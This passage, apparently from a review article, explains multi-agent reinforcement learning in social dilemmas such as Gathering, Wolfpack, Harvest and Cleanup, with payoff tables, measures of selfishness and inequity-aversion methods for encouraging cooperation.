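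Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a) from the agent's view instead of storing a separate value for every state and action. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. An agent saw 15 cells ahead and 10 to either side, and had eight actions: stepping in four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. It acted at random early in training, and by the end took a random action a tenth of the time. Neither agent modelled how the other was learning.

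The experimenters varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a hit agent stayed out of play. After 40 million steps, they measured how often the agents fired, relative to the time both were in play. Agents that had trained with scarce apples and long removals fired more often than those that had trained with plentiful apples or short removals. DeepMind's summary for general readers, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, says the agents in the plentiful worlds learned to "peacefully coexist".

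For the payoff table, the team took cooperators from worlds with plenty of apples and short removals, and defectors from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. They then played these policies against each other at each combination of apple supply and removal length. Some combinations produced no dilemma, but most of those that did were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because an agent facing an aggressive rival gets time alone with the apples only if it is aggressive too, since the two then take turns removing each other.

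### Wolfpack

In the second world, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf can catch the prey alone, but the reward is larger when both are within the radius. The larger reward represents the idea that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers better than one.

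The measure of defection was two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so a pair that always hunted together would score 0 and a pair of lone hunters would score 1. Increasing either the reward for joint captures or the capture radius led to more wolves per capture. The reward result is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because a larger radius takes in more distant wolves and so raises the count even if the wolves move exactly as before.

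The wolves found two ways to cooperate. Some pairs met first and then hunted side by side. In other pairs, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before attacking. The estimated payoff tables for Wolfpack included all three classic games, depending on the settings.

### Why larger networks had opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues compared two sizes of neural network and found that agents with the larger network defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. A theory based only on the payoff table would not predict this difference, because both worlds can produce the table of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

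Their explanation is that the harder skill was hostile in one world and cooperative in the other. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to remove the rival it must track and hit a moving target. A wolf hunting alone can also ignore its partner, but to hunt together the two must arrive at the same time. In both cases, the larger network made the harder policy easier to learn.

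The explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not isolate difficulty as the cause. One could test this by giving the agents in Gathering a beam that aims itself. If the explanation is right, small networks should then defect about as often as large ones. The comparison also covers only two network sizes, both very small, so it does not establish a general rule about whether more capable agents are more cooperative. The effect reversed between two worlds with the same kind of payoff table, which is a reason to doubt that such a rule exists.

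In both worlds, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more. In Gathering this was probably because an attack brings a reward only afterwards, when the attacker is alone with the apples. In the standard theory of repeated games, by contrast, patience helps to sustain cooperation, because a patient player has more to lose from future retaliation. These agents could take retaliation into account only through the rewards they had experienced. When apples were plentiful enough, even patient agents did not learn to attack, since one agent could not have collected them all anyway.

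The other setting was how many past steps each agent stored in memory to learn from. A larger memory reduced defection in both worlds. The team suggests that more experience with the other agent helped potential victims dodge in Gathering and helped wolves coordinate in Wolfpack.

### A Stag Hunt on a grid

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) kept the payoffs fixed and varied the environment's dynamics. Two agents share a 5 × 5 grid with one stag and two plants. If both agents stand on the stag's cell, each gains 25 points. An agent alone there loses 1 point, and an agent on a plant gains 2. An agent freezes after its first reward, and the episode ends when both have received one.

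The team made eight versions of this world, varying whether the agents started in fixed or random cells, whether the stag started in the centre or in a random cell, and whether it moved towards the nearest agent or at random. In five versions, agents that learned independently earned well over the 4 points that two foragers collect between them, but less than the 50 points that a pair earns by always hunting. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always foraged.

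Yasir and colleagues then changed how they trained agents in those three versions. For the first half of training, they removed the reward for plants and deducted 0.5 points per step, so agents could make a net gain only by hunting together. When the original rules were restored, the agents kept hunting and earned much more than foragers. The team used these hunters and the earlier foragers to estimate a payoff table. In one version, two hunters earned about 10.8 points each, two foragers about 1.9 each, and a hunter paired with a forager about 0.5. As in a Stag Hunt, these payoffs give an agent reason to forage out of fear that its partner will forage, but not out of greed.

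The paper attributes the failure to the complexity of the environment, but agents learned to hunt in a fourth version where the stag moved randomly and started in a random cell, so more randomness did not always make things worse. The paper also calls foraging the "risk-dominant" choice. The usual test of risk dominance compares the average earnings of each choice against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage. Hunting does better on this test, earning (25 − 1)/2 = 12 on average compared with 2 for foraging. Hunting earns more on average as long as the chance of being joined is above about 12 percent.

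A more likely cause is that untrained partners almost never reach a wandering stag at the same moment, so the chance that a partner will join the hunt stays below even that low threshold while the agents are learning. As in Gathering and Wolfpack, the difficulty of carrying out a policy can matter as much as its payoff.

### Measuring conflict in larger groups

A payoff table needs a dimension for each agent, so it becomes unwieldy with more than two. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses Schelling diagrams, which show how one agent's payoffs for cooperating and for defecting depend on the number of other agents who cooperate.

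Suppose each of five agents can spend 3 points of effort to produce 10 points that all five share equally. Each contribution gives every agent 2 points.

| Other agents who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Payoff from defecting | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Everyone receives 7 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect, but each agent always gains 1 by defecting. Hughes and colleagues define a game as having fear if defecting gives a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed if it does so when many others cooperate. This example has both. A group version of the Stag Hunt would have only fear, because cooperating would give the higher reward when many others cooperate.

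To draw the diagrams for Harvest and Cleanup, two grid worlds with five agents, the researchers forced some agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they prevented cooperators from picking apples where few were left, and in Cleanup, they took away the defectors' ability to clean. The lines therefore compare policies that the researchers chose. They are also averages over all cooperators or all defectors, so they would not show whether one cooperator did most of the cooperating.

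### Putting a number on the conflict

A Schelling diagram shows the pattern of incentives but gives no single measure of their strength. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, propose one. They add to each player's payoff a fraction α of everyone's total payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own choice. In the two-player dilemmas above, it is the defector's gain divided by the loss to the pair:

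α = (T − R) / (2R − T − S), if T > R.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 4 and lowers the pair's total from 20 to 15, so α = 4/5. At that value, cooperating and defecting are worth the same, since 10 + 0.8 × 20 and 14 + 0.8 × 15 both equal 26. In the group of five, a lone defector gains 1 and lowers the group's total by 7, so α is only 1/7.

The Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of zero because nobody gains by leaving mutual cooperation. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, point out that the measure deals only with greed. Their formula leaves out S, so it agrees with the one above only when S is zero. They also extend the measure to two-player sequential dilemmas by taking the highest level in any critical state, where the players face a dilemma. But they set α by hand in their experiments because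 the extended measure was too complex to compute.

A game can have a selfishness level of zero even when the players' interests conflict. Apt and Schäfer show that a constant-sum game, where the players' total payoff never changes, has a level of zero if it has a pure Nash equilibrium and an infinite level otherwise. The selfishness level measures how much players must care about the total payoff for the best joint outcome to be stable, so it cannot serve as a general scale from cooperation to competition.

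*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that also responds to fear. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while every agent still prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. A high self-interest level therefore indicates an easier dilemma, unlike a high selfishness level, which indicates a harder one. The two measures have the following values for the three games in the example.

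| Game | Selfishness level | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 0.57 |
| Chicken | 4.00 | 0.56 |

The Stag Hunt is the easiest of the three games by the first measure. It is harder than the Prisoner's Dilemma by the second, because agents must share more before cooperating is worthwhile even with a partner who defects. The first measure suits agents that already cooperate and might be tempted to stop, and the second suits agents that cannot rely on their partners.

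*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), which gives the measure for single-round games, predicts that the self-interest level will usually fall as a group grows. The shared task fits this prediction. Five agents can each keep up to two thirds of their reward and still prefer to contribute, but ten agents sharing the same 10 points can each keep only one third. The limit is lower because each contribution returns 1 point instead of 2 to the agent that makes it.

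Nobody can calculate the level directly on a grid, so Willis and colleagues estimate it. They first train agents on their own rewards, which often makes them selfish, and then gradually increase reward sharing. In one of their games, where seven agents harvest apples, the group's total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33 percent of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29 percent. Below 29 percent it stayed about the same. The jump is large, but its position is approximate because each setting had five training runs and the standard deviation at 33 percent was 171.

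Willis and colleagues also give a stricter definition of a dilemma, which requires the group's total reward to rise whenever an agent switches to cooperation. Yasir and colleagues' Stag Hunt doesn't meet this condition. Two foragers earn 4 points between them, but if one switches to hunting alone, the pair earns only 1. Even agents that shared all rewards equally would need some assurance that their partner would join the hunt.

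### An adjustable mix

Instead of measuring the conflict in a given world, Pant and Yu built a set of twenty environments in which the experimenter can change how much agents care about each other. Coopetition-Gym is not a grid world. At each step, an agent chooses one number, its level of cooperation, between zero and a maximum. The same environment can then reward the agents in three ways. Under private reward, each agent receives its own payoff πᵢ. Under cooperative reward, all receive the average payoff. Under integrated reward, agent i receives

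Uᵢ = πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼ·πⱼ, summed over the other agents j,

where the weight Dᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, is how much agent i values agent j's payoff. The weights need not be equal. In the environment based on the Samsung and Sony venture, Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's is 0.64, because Sony depended more on Samsung's factories.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, if each agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of D relative to its own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 10 + 10D and exploiting one is worth 14 + D. Cooperating is therefore better when D exceeds 4/9. This matches the self-interest level of 9/13, or about 0.69, because an agent that keeps 9/13 of its reward and gives away 4/13 values its partner's payoff at 4/9 of its own.

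Pant and Yu trained sixteen learning algorithms in every environment under all three kinds of reward. They claim that the ranking of the algorithms depends on where the reward falls on the scale from competition to cooperation. This is plausible, since private rewards reduce the credit-assignment problem that shared rewards create. But the evidence comes from agents that only choose a single number, whereas aiming, chasing and waiting mattered in Gathering and Wolfpack. The three kinds of reward also cover only part of the scale, because private reward leaves the environment's existing mix of interests unchanged and none of the three makes the game zero-sum.

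### Is peaceful coexistence cooperation?

Agents in Gathering may have been peaceful partly because they lacked skill. Those with small networks attacked less, which Leibo and colleagues attribute in part to their not having learned to aim. A threshold on beam use would still class such an agent as a cooperator. This does not distort payoff estimates, because a rival that never attacks has the same effect whatever the reason. However, the reason is crucial for predicting what the agent will do after more training.

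The agents in plentiful worlds may have been able to attack, but they had nothing to gain from it, so staying peaceful required no restraint. When apples were scarce, the same learning method produced aggressive agents.

Under a stricter definition, an agent cooperates only if it can defect, has a reason to (greed or fear), and still follows the policy that is better for the group. By that standard, neither the unskilled agents nor the well-fed ones cooperated, and "coexistence" is a better word for what they did. Experimenters can test for the difference by making apples scarce or supplying the missing skill, then letting the agents keep learning. A lack of skill can also look like defection, as with Mao and Perrault's river-cleaning agents.

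### Is a pecking order cooperation?

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learned to avoid fights by yielding to particular opponents. Their game, Chicken Coop, has no grid. In each episode, six agents form random pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken, choosing "hawk" (attack) or "dove" (yield). Two doves receive 0 each and two hawks receive −10 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk receives 5 and the dove −2. Each agent has its own neural network, observes only which opponent it faces, and has no built-in notion of rank.

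The team trained 300 populations. In each one, pairs settled into fixed roles, with one agent usually playing hawk and the other dove. The populations formed 248 different hierarchies, which suggests that rank came from chance events in each population's history. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. When the team added noise to the agents' information about which opponent they faced, the relationships weakened, so the hierarchy depended on recognising opponents.

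The hierarchies could also outlast the agents that formed them. After the team placed two experienced agents among four new ones, a median of 80 percent of the relationships among the new agents matched the old hierarchy, compared with 50 percent by chance. When an agent plays hawk against a superior, the superior usually plays hawk too and the agent loses 10 points, so newcomers learned their ranks from the penalties they took against experienced agents.

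These payoffs do not form a social dilemma in the sense of Leibo and colleagues, because T + S = 3 is more than 2R = 0, which violates the third condition. A hawk and a dove together earn more than two doves, so the hierarchy produces the highest total that a pair can reach, but it divides that total very unequally. In a hierarchy without cycles, where every agent sticks to its role, the top agent averages 5 points per round and the bottom one −2.

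Whether this counts as cooperation depends partly on what it is compared with. If all six agents always played dove, each would receive 0, and the two lowest-ranked agents would be better off than in the hierarchy. But this is unstable because any agent could gain 5 by attacking. If the agents could not tell their opponents apart, in the stable outcome where they all behave the same way, each would attack 5/13 of the time and average −0.77. Five of the six ranks do better than that in the hierarchy. Taking turns would give every agent 1.5, but these agents cannot tell whose turn it is.

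The agents have learned to coordinate, since each pair avoids a fight in which both would lose 10 points. Both gain from this, but their interests conflict over who takes the prize, so the hierarchy is a case of semi-cooperation. The subordinate's yielding is weaker evidence of cooperation than the high total suggests. It yields because losing 2 points is better than losing 10, and it would attack if its opponent stopped attacking.

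## Shared resources and public goods

In many grid worlds, the agents' choices determine who takes the prize, as in a game of Chicken, and also how much food there will be later. Their effect on the food supply creates two dilemmas that are easy to confuse.

Agents can take too much from a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, which is open to anyone and regrows only if enough is left. They can also contribute too little to a public good, such as a dyke that keeps a whole village dry, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. Hughes and colleagues built Harvest to represent the first problem and Cleanup to represent the second.

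An agent that does nothing counts as a cooperator in Harvest, because it leaves the apples alone. In Cleanup the same agent is free-riding, or benefiting from a public good without helping to provide it. The two worlds also differ in how many agents must cooperate. In Harvest, one greedy agent can strip a patch of apples that everyone else has spared, while a few agents in Cleanup can keep the river clean for the whole group.

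### How apples regrow

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built the grid world known in later versions as Commons Harvest. Agents collect apples worth 1 point each in episodes of 1,000 steps. At each step, a harvested apple regrows with a probability that depends on the number of apples within two cells of it.

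| Apples nearby (L) | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

Once agents have picked every apple in a patch, it stays bare until the next episode. Agents can fire a beam that removes anyone it hits from play for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change anyone's score, but the removed agent cannot collect apples, and the attacker loses time chasing and aiming.

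Suppose five apple cells form a plus sign, far from any other apples, so that each cell is within two cells of the other four. For 500 steps, the agents leave a fixed number of apples unpicked and pick each new apple as soon as it appears.

| Apples left standing | Empty cells | New apples per step | New apples in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.03 | 15 |
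| 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 25 |

An agent that takes the last apple in a patch earns 1 point and makes the group lose about 20. The group would earn even more if agents let the patch recover and then always left three apples.

Whether the agent should take the last apple depends on its patience and on the other agents. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, those 20 future apples are worth about 3.9 points now, so a lone agent should leave the apple. If twelve agents would share the new apples equally, each share is worth only about 0.33 points, so an agent does better by taking the apple even if it is certain the others would leave it. Letting the patch recover to three apples first raises the share to about 0.5 points, still less than the 1 point from taking the apple now. Without discounting, an equal share would be worth about 1.7 points. A perfectly patient agent would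 therefore take the apple only out of fear that another agent would, whereas the impatient agent would also take it out of greed.

Perolat and colleagues confirmed that a learner alone on a small map harvested its orchard sustainably. Its policy came close to the best possible one.

The growth constants differ between versions of the game. With one apple nearby, Hughes and colleagues set the chance of regrowth at 0.005, while the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) give 0.001 for a version with closed rooms. In the example, leaving the last apple would bring in 10 new apples at the first rate and 2 at the second, instead of 20. Agents that strip a patch in one version may therefore give up much less than agents that do so in another.

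### Four measures of how a group is doing

An agent's own score is a poor indicator of the state of the orchard, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for the whole group. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ agent i's total undiscounted reward in that episode. Each measure is an average over episodes; the formulas below are for a single episode.

- Total welfare, which the paper calls efficiency, is the group's reward per step: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T.
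- Equality is E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ). The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality.
- Sustainability is S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects a reward.
- Peace is P = (N·T − Z) / T, where Z is the number of steps that all agents together spend out of play after a hit. It equals the average number of agents in play.

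Three agents might spend 100 steps in an orchard in several ways, for example these three. In the first, the rush, they strip the orchard of apples early and share them equally. In the second, the territory case, agent 1 holds the best patch and drives the other two away. In the third, the late harvest, they wait too long and leave many apples uneaten.

| | Rush | Territory | Late harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
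| Apples per agent | 10, 10, 10 | 36, 6, 3 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Average step of collection | 20, 20, 20 | 50, 45, 40 | 80, 80, 80 |
| Steps out of play | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 25, 50 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Total welfare | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Equality | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Sustainability | 20 | 45 | 80 |
| Peace | 3.00 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

In the territory case, the differences between pairs of agents are 30, 33 and 3. The double sum counts each pair twice, which gives 132. Dividing by 2 × 3 × 45 = 270 gives 0.49, so equality is 0.51. The agents spend 75 steps out of play, so peace is (300 − 75)/100 = 2.25.

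Total welfare is highest in the territory case, though two of the three agents get less there than in the rush. The late harvest is best or joint best on the other three measures, but it gives the group the least food. A high sustainability score means only that agents collected their rewards late, which a group can do by wasting food. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the apples left on the map, which measures the stock directly but would also favour the late harvest.

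The equality formula also has problems. If one agent takes everything, E is 1/N, so the lowest score depends on the size of the group. If nobody earns anything, the formula divides zero by zero. With negative rewards, E can fall below zero, and it can also be perfect when the whole group does badly. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, reports a version of Cleanup with a penalty for each cleaning shot, in which every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality was 1.00 and total welfare was −2.87.

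### Learning to ruin the orchard

Perolat and colleagues trained a group of independent learners on an open map, and the agents passed through three phases. The first, which the paper calls "naïvety", lasted about 900 episodes. The agents began by wandering at random and eating any apples they came across. They gradually learned to head for dense patches and to stop firing the beam, because firing it brought no benefit they could detect. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode of this phase.

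In the next phase, "tragedy", every agent had become good at harvesting and the orchard had no time to recover. At the worst point, the stock ran out about 500 steps into the episode, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. Each agent's learning algorithm was still adjusting its policy to increase that agent's own return. Scores fell because the agents had become skilled at harvesting, though someone looking only at the scores might have concluded that they were getting worse at the game.

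The "maturity" phase began at about episode 1,500. The agents learned that when apples were scarce, hitting a rival left more for the attacker, and they then began to use the beam even when apples were more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, but total welfare and sustainability rose to slightly above their levels before the tragedy. Agents that were out of play could not harvest, so fewer competed for the apples at any moment, and the stock survived to the end of the episode.

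The researchers also trained agents without the beam, and those agents frequently exhausted the orchard. This is good evidence that the beam helped save the stock, but it does not show how much of the effect came from having fewer harvesters and how much from agents defending particular places. Removing agents at random for the same amount of time could separate the two.

The recovery is weak evidence of cooperation, because the pressure on the orchard fell partly through force.

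### Territory and inequality

If an agent can keep others away from a patch, it can eat whatever grows from the apples it leaves unpicked. The patch is then effectively private property, and its owner faces the same problem as the lone agent in the small orchard.

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents to see whether learners would discover this. That agent learned to control a small part of the map, where it kept the apples at a healthy level and collected more than the others. It did this partly by pushing the eleven unarmed agents into the rest of the orchard, which they generally exhausted.

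The team next gave every agent the beam and varied the walls. Where each region had a single entrance, one agent could keep the others out, and inequality rose. With more entrances, or no walls, exclusion was harder and rewards were more equal. The agent that first learned to exclude others could take most of the reward for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up on a map with four similar regions, but never did on a map where one region had denser, faster-growing apples.

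The equality score of a single episode does not show whether an advantage is temporary or permanent. A group whose members take turns holding the best territory in successive episodes can score as low in each episode as a group with one permanent owner. Adding up each agent's rewards over many episodes before computing equality would distinguish the two groups.

Exclusion can protect a stock, but agents may exclude each other more than is good for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared policies that fire the beam with policies that do not. Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that fired, whatever the others did, so the only stable outcome was for every agent to use the beam. However, the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not use it.

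### The river in Cleanup

In Cleanup, the apples' growth depends on a river some distance from the orchard. As Hughes and colleagues describe it, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until waste covers 40 percent of it. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up, and stops at that point. If w is the share of the river covered by waste, the chance of a new apple is

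p = 0.125 × (1 − w/0.4) for w below 0.4, and p = 0 otherwise.

The chance of apple growth is 0.125 when the river is clean and half that when the river has 20 percent waste. The paper's appendix gives the chance as 0.125x, where x is the saturation of the river. Taken literally, this would make apples grow faster in a dirtier river. The formula above treats x as the unsaturated share, which matches the paper's main text. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) also describes a linear decline to zero.

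Each episode starts with the river just past saturation, so nobody can eat until an agent goes there and clears waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns nothing, and the new apples appear in the orchard, where other agents may already be waiting.

The clean river is a public good, but the apples are not, because once one agent eats an apple, the others can't. The agents therefore have to agree, in effect, on who cleans the river, while also competing for the apples that grow as a result.

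### Why self-interested learners free-ride

The incentives can be seen in a simplified orchard with five agents, where each agent either eats all the time or spends half its time cleaning and half eating. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) compares the same two types of policy to check that its version of Cleanup is a social dilemma. If each part-time cleaner adds 50 apples per 100 steps, and agents share the apples in proportion to their time in the orchard, an agent collects the following number of apples per 100 steps.

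| Other agents who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it also cleans | 5.6 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| If it only eats | 0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 42.9 | 66.7 |

If all five agents clean, they share 250 apples, but each would gain by leaving the cleaning to the other four. The only stable outcome is for exactly two agents to clean, because no agent then gains by switching, and the group produces just 100 apples. Like the game of Chicken, this example has greed without fear. An agent would rather clean than starve, but would prefer that others clean.

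*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar result in its version of Cleanup. Even exploited cooperators earned more than agents did when everyone defected. If this holds for a single cleaner, self-interest should produce at least some cleaning, so it cannot by itself explain why a group leaves the river dirty.

A likely explanation is that cleaning is hard to learn. An agent that cleans gets no immediate reward. It benefits only after enough waste has gone, an apple has grown and the agent has walked back and reached it before the others. The learning algorithm has to connect that apple to cleaning the agent did many steps earlier, while other agents' cleaning and eating also affect the result. By contrast, an agent that stays in the orchard gets a reward whenever anyone else has cleaned. It can therefore learn to free-ride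 long before it learns what cleaning is worth.

Hughes and colleagues call these obstacles collective action and temporal credit assignment (linking an action to its delayed consequences). Their ordinary self-interested learners did poorly in both Harvest and Cleanup.

### Do the eaters exploit the cleaners?

Some groups of agents settle into roles. Hughes and colleagues penalised agents for earning more than others, and found groups of five in which two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's total reward was high.

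The split between cleaners and eaters in Cleanup resembles the division of labour in a kitchen where one cook fills the pot and the other serves. Both cooks earn points from the same soup, but the eaters keep all the apples they pick and give the cleaners nothing. If all agents shared one reward, the same movements would be an ordinary division of labour.

In the simplified orchard, each of the two cleaners collects 12.5 apples and each eater collects 25. The cleaners do much better than they would if nobody cleaned, but worse than if all five agents took turns, which would give each agent 20. A cleaner that stopped would collect only 11.1, so cleaning is not a sacrifice. Under the stricter definition of cooperation, which requires a reason to defect, the cleaners are therefore not cooperating. The arrangement resembles the pecking order in Chicken Coop.

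The word "exploitation" fits better when a cleaner would earn more by stopping. If a third agent cleaned in the same orchard, it would collect 21.4 apples instead of the 25 it would get by not cleaning. It would be cooperating, and the remaining eaters would be free-riding on its cleaning.

A group can also divide the work without leaving anyone permanently worse off. Gallego used language models to write programs for ten Cleanup agents. Each program controlled all ten, and an agent lost 1 point for each cleaning shot. Programs designed for the highest total welfare assigned some agents to clean all the time. With the better of the two models, this gave a total welfare of 3.20, equality of 0.55 and a return of −211 for the worst-off agent. When the goal was to help the worst-off agent, the same model's program rotated the cleaning among the agents. Total welfare was almost unchanged at 3.16,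 equality rose to 0.98 and the worst-off agent's return rose to 290. With the other model, total welfare fell from 3.12 to 2.57. Rotation therefore need not reduce total welfare much, but it is harder to organise. None of these agents could refuse its turn, so the results don't show whether self-interested agents would accept a rota.

Gallego argues that games like Cleanup need an explicit mechanism for fairness, but that efficient outcomes are also fair when every agent faces the same temptation. The evidence for the second claim is from Gathering, where programs written only to maximize total reward reached equality above 0.94. Perolat and colleagues' walled orchards are a counterexample, because agents with the same abilities still became very unequal. Gathering differs in that apples return on a fixed timer, so agents cannot destroy the stock, and the agents shared a single program that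 gave none of them a reason to seize territory.

Counting how often an agent cleans doesn't show whether it is free-riding. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a collection of worlds and tests for groups of agents, describes a seven-player version of Cleanup in which apples grow fastest when two players clean at once. In one test, four players clean much of the time and never react to what the other three do. The group does best if those three only eat, because more cleaning would waste their time.

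A more informative test is to make the cleaners stop and watch the eaters. If an eater then takes over the cleaning, it was leaving the work to others only while they were doing it. If it stays in the orchard and waits, it may be free-riding or may never have learned to clean. Experimenters could tell which by putting the agent alone in the world, where it must clean to eat.

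## What makes self-interested learners cooperate

Learners that pursue only their own apples do poorly in Harvest, where they must leave enough apples for regrowth, and in Cleanup, where someone has to clean a river without being rewarded for it. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing agents' preferences, their incentives or the way they learn. Some methods change preferences by adding other agents' results to the reward an agent learns from. Others change incentives by letting agents reward or penalize each other. A third group changes learning by making an agent take account of how its behaviour affects what the others learn.

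An agent with changed preferences still maximises its own reward, so its algorithm is as self-interested as before. But its reward is no longer the number of apples it gets, and it may end up with fewer apples.

### Envy and guilt as penalties

Hughes and colleagues adapted a 1999 model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal results. If agent i earns rᵢ in a group of N agents, its utility is

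Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1)·Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1)·Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0), where both sums are over the other agents j.

The first penalty applies when others earn more than the agent and works like envy. The second applies when the agent earns more than others and works like guilt.

Agents on a grid eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would be of little use. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals that decay over time, eᵢ(t) = γλ·eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t), where γ is the discount factor and λ sets the additional decay. Every agent can see every other agent's total. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

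Even with a weight of 0.05, the guilt penalty can cancel the reward for an apple, because it recurs at every step until the total has faded. Suppose γλ is 0.95 and one agent eats an apple while the other four have none. Its guilt penalties add up to 0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.05 × 20 = 1, which equals the reward for the apple. If the other four have eaten just as much, there is no penalty.

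In Cleanup, guilt improved cooperation but envy did not. A guilty agent can reduce its penalty quickly by cleaning, because the new apples let the others catch up. The groups described earlier, which had two steady cleaners, were made up of guilty agents. An envious agent can fine the eaters, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

Envy worked much better than guilt in Harvest. Agents there can fine each other with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the agent it hits. A selfish agent has little reason to fine a greedy neighbour, because it alone loses the point while the whole group shares the larger stock of apples. An envious agent has a reason, because in the example above it loses 5/4 × 20 = 25 points when a rival gets a single apple, and a fine would keep the rival's running total below the others' for dozens of steps. One envious agent among five was enough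 to make the harvest sustainable. Guilt helped only slightly, because the right apples to leave depend on an arrangement that changes quickly, and the penalty is only a noisy signal of which they are.

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalties, and the benefits disappeared. This supports their explanation that inequity aversion works by linking an action to a penalty long before apples run short.

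Both penalties have drawbacks. Every fine removes 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples, and the envious groups in Harvest lost a large part of their gains to fines. Envy also does not make agents care about others. In a small test with two rooms, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, although this gained them no apples.

Guilt avoids this waste, but an agent without it can easily exploit guilty agents by eating while they clean. Hughes and colleagues found that agents cooperated in Cleanup only when all of them had the guilt penalty. They expect larger problems to need a hybrid approach. Guilt might motivate agents to clean while envy deters free-riders, but the main experiments tested the two penalties separately.

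### Sharing rewards and mixing preferences

Reward sharing, which Willis and colleagues used to estimate the self-interest level, changes preferences without comparing agents. If each agent keeps a share s of its own reward, its utility is

Uᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(N − 1)·Σ rⱼ.

In a seven-agent harvest game, a small increase in sharing nearly doubled the group's total reward. Sharing has an advantage over envy because it never gives an agent a reason to reduce a neighbour's reward.

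Hughes and colleagues argue that training agents to maximise the group's total reward, which might seem the simplest approach, creates a credit-assignment problem that grows with the group. Agents may also be unable to observe others' rewards, for privacy or other reasons, and agents trained on a group reward adapt to their particular partners. Partial sharing reduces the credit-assignment problem, because an agent's own actions still affect its reward more than its partners' actions do, but it doesn't help when agents can't observe others' rewards.

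Social Value Orientation, a concept from psychology, describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes several orientations, including a competitive one, which maximises the difference between one's own result and others', a prosocial one, which maximises the collective total, and an altruistic one, which maximises others' results. For a learning agent, the orientation becomes a target for the ratio between its own reward and the others'. One way to write this is

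Uᵢ = rᵢ − w·|θ* − θ|,

where θ is the angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, θ* is the target angle and w is the strength of the preference. A target of 45 degrees means equal rewards.

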